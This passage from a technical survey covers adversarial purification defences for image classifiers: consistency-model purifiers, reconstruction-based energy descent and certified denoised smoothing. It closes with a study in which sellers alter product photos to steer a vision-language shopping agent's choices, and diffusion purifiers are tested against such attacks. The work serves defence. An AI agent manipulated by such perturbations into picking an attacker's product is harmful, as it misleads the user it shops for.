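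DBLP goes further, to about 0.2 seconds per image. It uses a consistency model, a network that learns to jump from any point on the path between noise and picture directly to the end. The path runs through a compressed code $z$ of the picture instead of the pixels. During training, an attack on the classifier supplies a harmful perturbation $\epsilon_a$, and the noisy examples are

$$\tilde z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon+c_t\,\epsilon_a,\qquad c_t=\frac{\bar\alpha_T}{1-\bar\alpha_T}\cdot\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

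where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 as $t$ goes from 0 to $T$. The factor $c_t$ is zero at the clean end and $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$ at the noisy end, exactly what remains of a perturbation after the usual addition of noise. The network therefore learns a route that starts with the perturbation and ends without it. A second input, a map of the picture's edges, helps to preserve detail that the short route would lose.

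DBLP's reported robustness is high for such a fast purifier, but its table marks 59.4 per cent as the best $L_2$ result even though DiffPure and ADBM both score higher. Speed also helps the attacker, because a purifier with few steps is easier to differentiate exactly and each attack step takes less compute. But this makes honest evaluation easier too, which is partly why Nguyen and colleagues kept their process short.

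DBLP also gives up one of the advantages that supporters claim, since its training uses attacked images and a particular classifier. Dou and colleagues make a similar trade. Their purifier is a form of energy descent whose energy is a reconstruction error. A network hides some patches of the image and predicts them from the rest, and the purifier repeatedly changes the image to make the predictions more accurate:

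$$x^{s}=\operatorname{Clip}\big(x^{s-1}-\lambda\operatorname{sign}\nabla_xL_{\text{rec}}(x^{s-1})\big).$$

Purification takes PGD steps that lower the reconstruction error, with a limit on how far the image may move. Perturbations raise this error because they make the network match the hidden patch to the wrong visible ones. Fine-tuning the network with the classification loss raised robust accuracy from 50.57 to 62.13 per cent, a larger gain than most changes to the purification process have produced. The fine-tuned purifier was still slow, taking 29.73 seconds for a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 12.39 for DiffPure. On ImageNet it was faster than DiffPure, at 62.52 seconds compared with 81.54.

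Another obvious combination, a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, has not worked well. Croce and colleagues tested five defences on a classifier that was already robust, and none improved it. One likely reason is that such a classifier has learned to tolerate small changes to original pictures, but not the larger changes that purification makes.

### A guarantee instead of a score

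Denoising can also provide a proof. RobustBench's documentation, as Ecosyste.ms reproduces it, exempts defences with concrete provable guarantees from the leaderboard's rule against randomness. The best-known example is randomised smoothing, the vote over many noisy copies of an image. An ordinary classifier performs badly on such copies, so denoised smoothing cleans each one before classification. If the correct label has probability $p$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then for any perturbation of $L_2$ size $r$ its probability is still at least

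$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, a perturbation of size 0.5 can lower the probability to about 91 per cent at most, and no perturbation smaller than 1.16 can bring it below one half. The proof treats the denoiser and the classifier as a single unknown function. Nguyen and colleagues describe the method's key assumption as the denoised images having the same distribution as the classifier's training data. If that assumption fails, accuracy suffers but the guarantee stays true.

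Unlike an empirical score, a certified score is therefore a lower bound that no future attack can reduce, apart from a small, known chance of error in estimating $p$. However, certification covers a smaller radius and needs many more runs. Even if 10,000 noisy copies of an image with $\sigma=0.5$ all received the right label, the certified radius at 99.9 per cent confidence would be about 1.6, short of the 1.74 needed to cover every perturbation at 8/255. Running those copies one after another, at 1.08 seconds each, would take three hours for that single image.

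### Web pages that an AI agent reads

Like image classifiers, AI agents that act on what they see on web pages need protection. A seller could alter a product photo to attract the agent. In November 2026, Lin, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* with an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model that processes images and text. The agent was shown a page with five products and had to choose the one named in the search box. The attacker could alter the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The changes were visible, but people could still recognise the products.

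Some of the perturbations were designed to survive the usual compression and resizing of web images. Without a defence, the agent chose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages. The main purifier was a version of *Divide and Conquer* that used four denoising evaluations instead of the official 200. It processed overlapping tiles at the page's full resolution and took 1.05 seconds per run, down from 45.57. The table gives the loss of accuracy on clean pages, then the accuracy under attack.

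| Defence | Clean loss (points) | Attacker does not know the defence (%) | Attacker knows the defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Random noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion, one fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| Divide and Conquer, four evaluations | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| The same with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

Diffusion clearly outperformed compression and noise for a similar loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Its advantage also held on 273 further pages with an attacker who didn't know the defence, where the four-evaluation purifier kept 83.2 per cent and the best simple method 44.0. Adapting the noise to the image did not help. *Divide and Conquer* adds more noise where the model's attention is strongest, but removing this feature changed accuracy by only 3.3 points, within the margin of error. A purifier that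 estimates the right noise level for each input kept 56.7 per cent, while a fixed level with the same loss of accuracy on clean inputs kept 75.0. The estimate did not rise for smooth perturbations because they looked too much like ordinary picture content.

The results for smooth perturbations are further evidence that a correct answer doesn't require a restored image. After purification with four evaluations, a median of 91 per cent of the perturbation's energy remained in the product photo, yet the agent usually chose correctly.

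Fine detail mattered more in a second task, answering questions about text in photographs. Shrinking each photograph to the diffusion model's usual 256 by 256 pixels before purification lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying at full resolution reduced the loss to 4.0 points, but only with a vote over 20 runs, which took about 28 seconds per photograph. With an average of four runs, the loss was 10.8 points. Purifying only the part of the input that the agent needed did not reduce the loss, because almost all of the loss came from that part.

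The attacker who knew the defence differentiated exactly through every denoising evaluation, but took only 60 steps and averaged two runs at each step. Lin and colleagues extended the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a restart. Accuracy fell from 95 to 80 per cent for the fixed noise level and from 97.5 to 95 per cent for the four-evaluation purifier. They did not run the longer attack on the version with more noise. Its 80.8 per cent is the most encouraging figure in the table, but it is the least tested of the three diffusion results.
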